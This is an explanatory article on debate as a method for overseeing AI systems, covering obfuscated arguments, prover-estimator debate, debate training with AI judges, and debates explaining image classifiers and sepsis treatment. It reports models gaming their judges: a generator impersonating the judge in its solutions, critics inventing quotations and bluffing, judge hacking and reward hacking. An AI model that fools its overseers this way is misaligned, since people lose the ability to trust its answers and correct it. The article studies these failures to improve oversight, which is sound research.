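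The judge could believe Bob when he says there must be an error somewhere. But Bob could lie and say the same thing if Alice's proof were sound. If the judge always believes him, she will reject every long proof, but if she ignores him, she will accept nearly every false one.

Checking more steps helps only slowly. Suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the proof is sound and that it contains one error at a random place. If she checks *k* different steps and finds them all correct, the probability that the whole proof is sound becomes

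1 ÷ (2 − *k*/100).

If a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one error, a judge who can recognize the error when she checks that step still learns little from checking a few steps. After she checks one step and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound is 50.3%. After ten steps without an error it is 52.6%, and after fifty it is 66.7%. To be confident, she has to check nearly every step, which is the work the debate was meant to save her.

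Multiplying the 99% figures does not help either, because it gives the judge the same result for a sound proof as for Alice's false one. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole 100-step proof would be sound with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Alice can construct such an argument without much skill. To defend a false claim *F*, she picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, "if *A*, then *F*" is wrong, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, then *A* is the mistake. She can split each assertion again in a similar way. After seven rounds she has 128 assertions, only one of which is wrong, and she doesn't know which.

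### Could a judge learn to recognise such arguments?

In a well-known example, *N* is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that *N* is not prime, but both debaters may be unable to find its factors. *Debate update* and later papers describe a liar who claims that *N* has no factors, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false but would have to factor *N* to say which. In this case, the judge might notice that the liar has turned an easy question into a much harder one.

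Flaws in the physics arguments were harder to spot. Barnes argued both sides of a debate about water squirting from pipes. A separate argument involving perpetual motion made her fairly sure that the dishonest side's conclusion was wrong, but she could not find the flaw in that side's reasoning. She and Christiano came to think that a liar could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they had studied. In *Debate update* (2020), they wrote that they saw no way to distinguish some of these arguments from honest ones.

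Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. An expert may recognise the right answer quickly, using concepts and instincts that took years to acquire. To convince a layperson, she has to replace them with many small steps. Her argument may have little to do with how she reached the answer, so even an honest debater's argument can justify an answer without being a faithful explanation of it.

It is uncertain how often the problem would arise in practice. Barnes told Filan that her team had not firmly established the problem by experiment. They had written some such arguments, reviewed them and concluded that a practised liar could produce more. She has since suggested that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

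Later tests confirm that recognising a bad argument and finding its flaw are different skills. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on long solutions in which experts had marked any errors. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but worse at saying what the error was. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. On medical questions, a clinician identified the error in 34% of the flawed solutions, and the best model did so in 80%.

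Flaws were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the flaw in 40% of these arguments and human programmers found it in 26%, although the programmers often disagreed about what the flaw was. This matters for explanation because a person who already accepts a decision has little reason to look for a flaw in the case for it. Newer models would probably score higher on the whole test, but the problem would remain because a stronger model arguing dishonestly could also hide errors better.

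### Paying for estimates instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2025, changes what the honest opponent has to do. Bob no longer has to find the error. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

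1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, says how probable he thinks it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into a few sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the two repeat the process for that one.
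5. When a sub-claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true.

Alice gets a small payment at the start if Bob's first estimate favours her answer. After that, she earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Her payment in each round is proportional to

*a*(*v* − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that Bob gave to the claim under discussion. The number *a* is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. In the last round, *v* is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, a random draw from Bob's own probabilities for the sub-claims determines *v*, so he loses points if his new estimates contradict his old one. Bob always loses what Alice gains. Later rounds carry more weight, so that a lie which comes out at the end costs more than it earned along the way.

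Consider the false proof again, with all 100 steps as sub-claims. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is 99% likely to be sound. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is sound, she gains 0.01, and if it is the faulty one, she loses 0.99. On average she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Calling the estimate too high reverses the signs, so the average is still zero. Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding an error that she cannot find herself, and Bob avoids losing even if he does not find it.

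Bob needs to know roughly what Alice knows. If she knew which step was faulty and he did not, she could pick that step, say his estimate was too high and gain 0.99. Irving made this condition explicit in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the method. He expected it to hold if the two debaters were copies of one model and Bob could see Alice's reasoning, but not if Alice were a stronger model.

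### Why the argument must be stable

Now suppose the 100-step proof is sound and Bob is the liar. He can give the same estimates as before. Alice picks any step, says 99% is too low and gains 0.01 points. So an honest prover with a sound proof ends up only 0.01 points ahead of a dishonest one with a false proof. Developers would need a very large number of debates to train a model on such a small difference.

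The theorem therefore works well only for arguments whose conclusions remain reliable when there is a small doubt about each step. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In the 100-step proof, an error in any step invalidates the proof, so ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step can mean up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

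*Avoiding Obfuscation* contrasts this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose two-thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A 1% doubt about each study then adds at most 4% doubt about the conclusion.

If an argument has *d* levels of sub-claims, an honest prover who can answer all of them correctly earns an average of at least

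1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹,

however Bob plays. A prover who gives the right answer to only a share *c* of the questions can earn at most *c* times this amount, plus a small error term, if Bob plays well. She therefore does best by being right. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, provided that she offers few sub-claims at a time. The bound on his effort grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round, so in practice she would have to split a 100-step proof into nested groups.

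The limit on what a dishonest prover can earn holds even without a stable argument. In that case, the method will fail to reward some true answers, but it won't reward false ones instead. This guarantee covers average payments over many questions, so a judge could still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version lists them as additional authors.

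In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it did not solve her original examples. The method still cannot handle any proof that needs every step to be correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

Credit decisions seem better suited than mathematics to the method, because they usually rest on many clues, none of them decisive alone. The 2018 form of debate handled such cases badly. But clues provide stability only if each can be wrong without the others being wrong. A low recorded salary, a low savings balance and a poor score from another agency look like three reasons to refuse CK a phone contract, but they amount to one if they all come from the same mistaken entry. Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is an open question whether human judges can tell when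 pieces of evidence are independent.

### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their experiment as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used two copies of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and questions about the long stories in QuALITY. Larger AI models stood in for the judge at the end of each debate. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, so the estimator could keep up with the prover's latest tactics.

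The training did not produce truthful arguments. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training methods may not find honest strategies even when the rewards favour honesty in theory.

This is weak evidence against the method itself. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the model may have been too small for the task. Guan and Hou also rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, whereas in the theorem it loses whatever the prover gains. Reading-comprehension questions also may not contain the hidden errors that the method was designed for. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

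### How little the judge has to read

If a debater can find the error, the judge's own work is tiny. In the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob gives the number of a step that he says is wrong. Each step turns two bits into one, so the judge reads only that number, the step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, she reads at most

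log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. A million steps require about 23 bits and a trillion about 43, because doubling the length of the computation adds just one bit. The paper's summary figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input is therefore a rough guide, since longer computations on the same input need more by this formula. No method could do much better, because any question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires the judge to read at least 20.

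A person supervising an AI system therefore need not spend much more time reading as the system's reasoning gets longer. The debaters do the extra work instead. Alice has to write out all trillion steps and Bob has to find the bad one, and the proof assumes that both have unlimited ability.

The bits also give the judge little information. Of the 23 bits in the million-step case, 20 only identify a step. If the steps of the 100-step proof were as elementary, the judge would read ten bits, seven to identify a step and three to check it. If Bob didn't know where the error was, those seven bits would only identify the step he guessed.

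A real argument also has few steps that anyone can check against a table. "People at this address are more likely to default" is a single step in an argument about CK, but settling it could take a debate of its own. The judge may also get such a step wrong. In 2025, Irving, writing for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggested letting the opponent overrule the judge on a small, fixed share of questions. Alice would then win only if her argument held up despite that many mistakes.

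Choosing the right share is difficult. A judge might be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask her, but trained debaters could steer their debates towards those questions.

### What one checked step explains

Barnes acknowledged to Filan that a person reading such a debate learns that the answer is correct if every unchallenged claim is true, but doesn't see why it is correct. As in the prime-counting debate, the reader has to trust that the opponent would have found any error, and cannot tell from the transcript alone whether that trust is justified.

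Suppose an AI system gives a 100-step argument for refusing CK a contract. The opponent disputes the step that reads her salary from a record, and CK checks the figure against her payslip. If the figures match, she has learned that one step is correct, but she still could not explain the refusal to anyone else or say whether a smaller contract would have been approved. The debate may have given her a good reason to accept the decision, but it has hardly explained it.

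If the figures differ, she learns much more. She knows exactly what is wrong with the argument and can demand a correction, even if she understands none of the other 99 steps. She still doesn't know whether the correct salary would have got her the contract, because the refusal might be right for other reasons. This kind of debate is more useful for contesting a decision than for understanding one that stands.

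Prover-estimator debate leaves the reader with even less. Bob gives only probabilities and states no objections in words. CK might learn that he considers a step 70% likely to be true, but not why he doubts it. *Avoiding Obfuscation* lists the lack of argument and counterargument among the method's shortcomings and expresses hope that later versions will restore them. Until then, the method is better suited to training a system to give right answers than to explaining to a person why an answer is right.

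## Training a model by debate with an AI judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, and training takes far more verdicts than people can give. A training run with 100 steps and 500 debates per step would need 50,000 verdicts. At ten minutes each, these would take a person more than 8,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The material to judge is also getting longer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their team's work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens.

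Researchers therefore use another AI model to judge the debates. In self-play, one model argues both sides, and each verdict becomes a numerical reward. After each batch of debates, training makes the model more likely to write speeches like those that earned high rewards. The judge normally stays the same throughout training. If it keeps making the same mistake, the model can learn to win by exploiting that mistake instead of by being right. Researchers call this judge hacking.

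This happens easily when the model has no opponent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems and rewarded them when an AI judge without an answer key accepted their solutions. The share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of all solutions were wrong but accepted. In a debate, an opponent would earn a reward for exposing such solutions, if it could get the judge to see the error.

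### Learning to defend an assigned answer

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), was the first work to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. The researchers used the QuALITY stories and a small debater, Meta's Llama 3 8B. Their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained further on people's verdicts from earlier story debates and consultancies. Irving and colleagues had planned this kind of judge in 2018. Without the extra training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although advisers were right only half the time.

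At each of its two turns, the debater wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers continued the debate to the end from each version and recorded how confident the judge was in the debater's answer. Training then favoured the version that led to more confidence on average, regardless of which answer was true.

In a tournament between versions of the model from different stages of training, the final version won 67% of its debates and the first won 31%. Judges were four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the final version debated than when two copies of the first did. The final version's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which probably helped. When the researchers trained advisers similarly for consultancy, the advisers became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. In the trained adviser's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated material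 from its first.

The debaters seem to have learned something more general than how to persuade one judge. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. The debaters that won most often before the original judge also won most often before GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For advisers, the correlation was only 0.51.

Letting debaters reply to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% with double consultancy, in which neither side replies. The experiment also could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers, because each debater had to defend the answer it was assigned.

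### A generator, a critic and eight votes

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems and let it choose its own answers. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on rewards from an AI judge.

The same model played both the generator and the critic. The generator wrote a solution ending in an answer, and the critic read the solution and argued that it was wrong. Each could reason privately first, but the other and the judge saw only the final text. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. It solved about 67% of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

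For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Six favourable votes out of eight, for example, gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

They compared debate with two other ways of training the generator. In one, the same judge voted on solutions without hearing from a critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which shows roughly how much the model could have learned from perfect verdicts. On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

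(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by using the judge in place of the answer key.

A gain of two points is small, and the 45% is less precise than it looks. The researchers ran the training three times with the judge alone, four times with debate and only once with the answer key. They also acknowledge that they overstated their statistical confidence by counting several attempts at the same problem as independent.

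The results after the peak matter more, because a developer who needs a judge has no answer key to show when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, even while the generator's reward kept rising, whereas it stayed near its peak with debate.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it accepts *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones. Its score is

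(*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)].

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts 95% of both right and wrong answers scores 0, even though it would be correct 68% of the time if 70% of the answers were right. The judge's score fell steadily when it worked alone but held up for much longer when it heard from a critic.

The researchers also tried to protect the judge by showing it two solutions at once and asking for the better one, and, in another test, by making the generator write short numbered steps. Both methods did worse than the judge alone. Early debates with an untrained critic did about as well as the judge alone or worse, which suggests that the critic has to improve along with the generator.

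### What the two sides learned to write

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments into its solutions as though the judge or an opponent had written them. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

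With a critic, the generator stopped impersonating anyone, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. The critic found steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge often found these objections convincing. The critic also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

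The reward shaped this behaviour more than the instructions did. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but conceding earned no reward, and by the end it rarely did. A critic told to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

The reverse also happened when the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. Training taught it to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, because right answers were easier to defend. A company that tells its debaters to be honest but rewards them for winning should therefore expect them to do whatever wins.

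### Why the critic had to be brief

In early runs without a limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that accuracy collapsed during this training. The team then penalised the critic for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits kept the training stable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

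A critic limited to 150 words can name a faulty step, but it may not have room to explain a subtle error to someone who doesn't know the subject. The researchers acknowledge this and would prefer a way to prevent judge hacking that leaves the critic free to explain. For now, a critic given enough room to explain its objection can also overwhelm the judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic's writing, though brief, still used bold type and capitals and insisted that the judge reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. They want a generator whose solutions survive such attacks. After training, a developer would keep only the generator's first answer, as in the 2018 proposal.

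In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, with rewards based on the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right when rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from. Either way, explaining an error requires both recognising it and convincing a weaker listener of it, and a model that can do the first may still be unable to do the second.

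The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its responses under 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved without a reply. But the replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the arguments became less suitable for people to read even as the answers improved.

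### Better answers with worse objections

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and Kenton's group compares the two. In Wells's experiment, the generator also became more accurate at maths, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

Training by debate can make the judge harmful to rely on while still rewarding the generator for being right. Suppose the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The generator still does better by being right, because a right answer has a 20% chance of acceptance and a wrong one only 5%. A person who received only the generator's answer would benefit, but one who read the whole debate would find persuasive objections to correct solutions.

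Kenton and colleagues offer several reasons why their critic did less damage. The model that Wells's group trained could already solve most of the fairly easy problems it was given and judge most solutions to them. Kenton's group thinks this led Wells's group to handicap the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton's group used more capable models and harder problems, so both the generator and the critic had more to learn. They also adjusted all of the model's parameters.

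Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered. The rules about length may matter as much, since the DeepMind critic also dominated the judge until the researchers restricted it. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, whereas the generator has to prepare for every attack in advance.

### When an objection helps the judge

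Training on a judge's verdicts can work only if a critic's objections make those verdicts more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tested this on programming tasks and logic puzzles without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, chose whether to agree and gave reasons. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the first copy defended its solution and there was no critic.

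The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. If a model's solutions were right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepted all of them would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The last two columns of the table show how often judges that reached the correct verdict had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
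|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. Because these two conditions always occurred together, the study cannot show whether either would be enough on its own. The gain for the larger Qwen pair halved, to 7.3 points, when the judge had simpler instructions.

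*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account for a wider audience by the same team (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), illustrates the second condition with two examples. One task was to build a tree of *n* connected points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total *s*. The proposed program rejected only totals smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program after finding that it worked on the examples supplied with the task. The critic suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the smallest total is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

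In the other example, a program failed when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that falsely claimed the program had a special rule for zero, and it confidently dismissed the critic's correct objection.

The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the later replies. This makes the word limit in the DeepMind experiment seem less of a problem, because a failing input such as *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 fits easily into 150 words. A person could also check such an objection without being an expert programmer. Explaining a mistaken assumption behind a credit model would take longer.

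In June the team added maths problems and reported that debate helped in five of eight pairings. One of the new successes, gpt-oss on maths, is doubtful. The judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw the solution with no arguments. The critic may only have undone the harm caused by the first model's advocacy.

Elasky and colleagues also became more sceptical about the judges. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Still, the researchers now think much of the benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that is usually right. A researcher commenting on the post objected that the experiment tested an assisted grader more than debate, because a critic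 that is free to agree isn't an adversary.

### Letting the debaters agree

If a judge mostly copies the better-informed model, it might be simpler to let the models resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared this approach with debate, using 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In the debates, each model had to defend its answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the verdict.

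| Help for the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. Independent arguments without replies worked better, so the exchange itself seems to have made these weak judges do worse. Cooperation did best on average, but its advantage over debate came mostly from the weakest judges. Stronger judges did about three points worse with cooperation than with debate.

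The judge had little influence in the cooperative version. The two models agreed at least 96% of the time, and in the cases that the researchers checked, the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly reflects how often the models agreed on the right answer. The stronger model's original answer was right more often, 64.6% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on the wrong answer, and warn that people may then trust the result too much. They assume that the models are trying to find the truth. A lender's system and a copy of it might quickly agree that the lender was right, leaving a refused applicant with a single, uncontested account. Cooperation can help her if the models show her exactly where they disagreed and how they resolved it. The study did not test this on people or train the models to cooperate.

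### What still needs people

Computers can now run every step of debate training. One model writes the solutions and objections, another gives the verdicts, and training updates the first model based on those verdicts. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, people's role is to design the rules, audit the results and improve the method.

That role is hard to fill without an answer key. The DeepMind team knew the answers to the maths problems, so it could see that long objections were ruining the training. A lender that trained a model on credit decisions would have no such answers for the applicants it refused. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model's answers in place of the truth during audits, but those answers could be wrong too. Carro and colleagues, who found mixed results when untrained AI judges read debates, doubt that fully automated training is reliable enough for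 high-stakes uses.

A debate tuned to an AI judge would probably be only partly useful to a human reader. An objection that gives the reader a case to try helps anyone who can try it. But the DeepMind critic also produced capitals, invented quotations and complaints about wording, which don't help readers, because they sometimes won votes. People may see through some of these tricks more easily than the judge did, but fall for others that an AI judge would ignore. The judge in the 2024 experiment was at least trained on human verdicts, whereas the DeepMind judge was an ordinary language model closely related to the debaters and may have shared their blind spots.

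The solutions might be more useful to people than the debates. The DeepMind team instructed the generator to write reasoning that a less able judge could follow, and its solutions had to withstand a critic. But the judge voted only on the final answer, so flawed reasoning that reached the right number could still earn a full reward. The reward also did not depend on whether the written solution matched the private reasoning behind it, so the training gives no particular reason to expect a faithful explanation.

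None of these training experiments asked people to read the results. A simple test would be to show people solutions, some with known errors, along with objections the critic wrote before or after training. If people found more errors with the objections written after training, and didn't reject more correct solutions, then learning to persuade an AI judge would also have made the critic better at explaining mistakes to people.

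## Debates about a system's own reasons in image recognition and sepsis treatment

In the experiments described so far, judges had to decide whether an answer was right. A customer who was refused, such as CK, may also want to know what led the system to its decision. To argue about that, debaters need evidence of how the system works, and the first attempts to provide it came from image recognition.

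### Ears, fur and the features inside a classifier

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) had two AI players argue for and against a classifier's decision. Their illustration uses a picture labelled "cat". One player supports the label by pointing to the ears, and the other points to the fur, which a dog could also have. The first player adds the eyes, and the second answers with the forehead and nose.

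The players in this debate choose from features that the classifier computes, whereas debaters in the 2018 digit game revealed pixels of the picture. The first part of a classifier turns a picture into lists of numbers, and the second part uses those numbers to choose a label. The numbers vary continuously, so players have no fixed set of features to cite. The researchers therefore built a codebook, a limited collection of standard lists, and replaced each of the classifier's lists with the nearest one in the codebook. This is like matching every shade in a photograph to the closest colour on a paint chart. The replacement loses some detail, but it gives players a fixed set of entries to pick from.

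A second classifier, trained to reproduce the original's decisions from the codebook entries alone, scores the debate. After each pair of moves, it measures how much the two chosen features contributed to the decision. The more they contributed, the more the supporter gains and the opponent loses. At the end, the second classifier hides every feature that neither player cited and classifies the picture again. If the result matches only one player's answer, that player gains a further reward and the other receives a penalty.

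The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of pictures on which the debate's outcome matched the original classifier's decision. They tested debates on pictures of simple shapes, handwritten digits and animal faces, and the outcomes matched more often when the debates were long enough.

A faithful explanation should pass this test, but so can an unfaithful one. Suppose the classifier recognises cats by the sofas behind them, while the stand-in recognises them by their ears. The two will agree on every picture of a cat on a sofa. Taking the features from inside the classifier makes such a mismatch less likely, but the researchers hid features only from the stand-in. A more direct test would be to remove a feature from the original classifier's calculation and check whether its decision changed.

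A person may also be unable to understand the arguments. The researchers added the labels "ears" and "fur" to their illustration, but in the debate itself a player picks a codebook entry, which the reader sees as a highlighted patch of the picture. Kori, Glocker and Toni concede that features of complex images may have no meaning that people can understand. The two players' patches can also overlap, and the reader may then not know what either player has found there.

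### When the players read a feature differently

The successor to visual debates lets the players disagree about which side a feature supports. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) illustrate this in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* with two people discussing whether to eat at a pizzeria. One objects to the pineapple on the pizza, but the other likes pineapple and counts it in the pizzeria's favour.

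In the image version, one player argues for the classifier's top choice and the other for its second choice. Each player has its own small classifier. When the opponent cites a feature, the player adds it to the features already in the debate. It treats the feature as support if its confidence in the decision rises and as an attack if its confidence falls. Each player's reward depends on how confident it remains in its own side. The debate ends when the players agree or when new arguments are too similar to earlier ones, which is a simple way to address Rahwan's worry about arguing in circles.

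The researchers compared these debates with four standard methods that score the parts of a picture by how much they influence the decision. They used classifiers trained normally, classifiers trained with 10% of the labels switched, and untrained classifiers with random settings. The table gives the results for one type of network.

| Pictures | Classifier | Classifier was right | Debate matched classifier | Best other method matched classifier |
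|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | Normal | 92% | 96% | 74% |
| Human faces | Switched labels | 61% | 100% | 48% |
| Human faces | Untrained | 48% | 97% | 41% |
| Animal faces | Normal | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| Animal faces | Switched labels | 47% | 91% | 47% |
| Animal faces | Untrained | 32% | 72% | 36% |

The comparison probably favours the debates, because the researchers trained the stand-in to reproduce the classifier's decisions. A high score is also weak evidence that the debates help a person understand those decisions. The debates matched the decisions of one untrained classifier 97% of the time, although it had learned nothing about faces. A faithful account of a senseless decision should match it, but it may contain nothing for a person to understand.

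Another result casts doubt on the scores. With all its features, the stand-in named the right animal in 78% of the pictures, while the normal classifier was right in 96%, so the two disagreed on at least 18% of the pictures. When the stand-in used only the features from the debate, it matched the classifier 99% of the time. This may be because debates select the features that mattered most. It may also be because the classifier's top choice determines which player defends the decision and which codebook that player uses, which could reveal the decision even if the cited features had little to do with it.

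Kori and colleagues plan to study whether their debates can reveal shortcuts, such as a classifier relying on the background instead of the animal. Planting a known shortcut would make this a much stronger test of faithfulness, because the researchers would know the classifier's real reason and could check whether the players cited it.

### A sepsis treatment that has to win a debate

Debate can also change which decisions a system makes. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, tried this with treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. Doctors treating it must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

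The researchers used hospital records of 18,585 patients, divided into four-hour periods. Each period had 44 values, including heart rate, blood pressure, age and sex. A treatment policy is a program that uses these values to choose one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors. The researchers first trained a baseline policy on medical rewards alone. It gained 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller adjustments during treatment for signs of organ failure.

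They then trained a second policy whose reward in each period was

(1 − λ) × medical reward + λ × debate reward,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of the debate. One debater argued for the new policy's treatment and the other for the baseline's. They took turns showing the judge three values each from the patient's record. The new policy gained 5 points if the judge preferred its treatment, lost 5 if the judge preferred the baseline's, and gained nothing from a tie. For example, if λ is 0.25, a medical reward of −1 and a won debate give 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 5 = 0.5.

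The judge was a small neural network that saw only the six values and the two proposed treatments. It gave each treatment a score *J* for how well the evidence supported it. The probability that it preferred treatment *a* to treatment *b* was

e^*J*(*a*) ÷ (e^*J*(*a*) + e^*J*(*b*)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, give the first treatment a 73% chance of being preferred.

A trained network, not a doctor, judged these debates. The researchers assumed that a human judge would always prefer the treatment the patient's clinician had given, so they trained the network to choose it over another treatment picked at random. This tests whether the judge can recognise what clinicians do, but clinicians sometimes make mistakes, and doctors reading the same evidence might disagree.

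| How the six values were chosen | Judge preferred the clinician's treatment |
|---|---|
| At random | 65% |
| By SHAP, a standard explanation method | about 70% |
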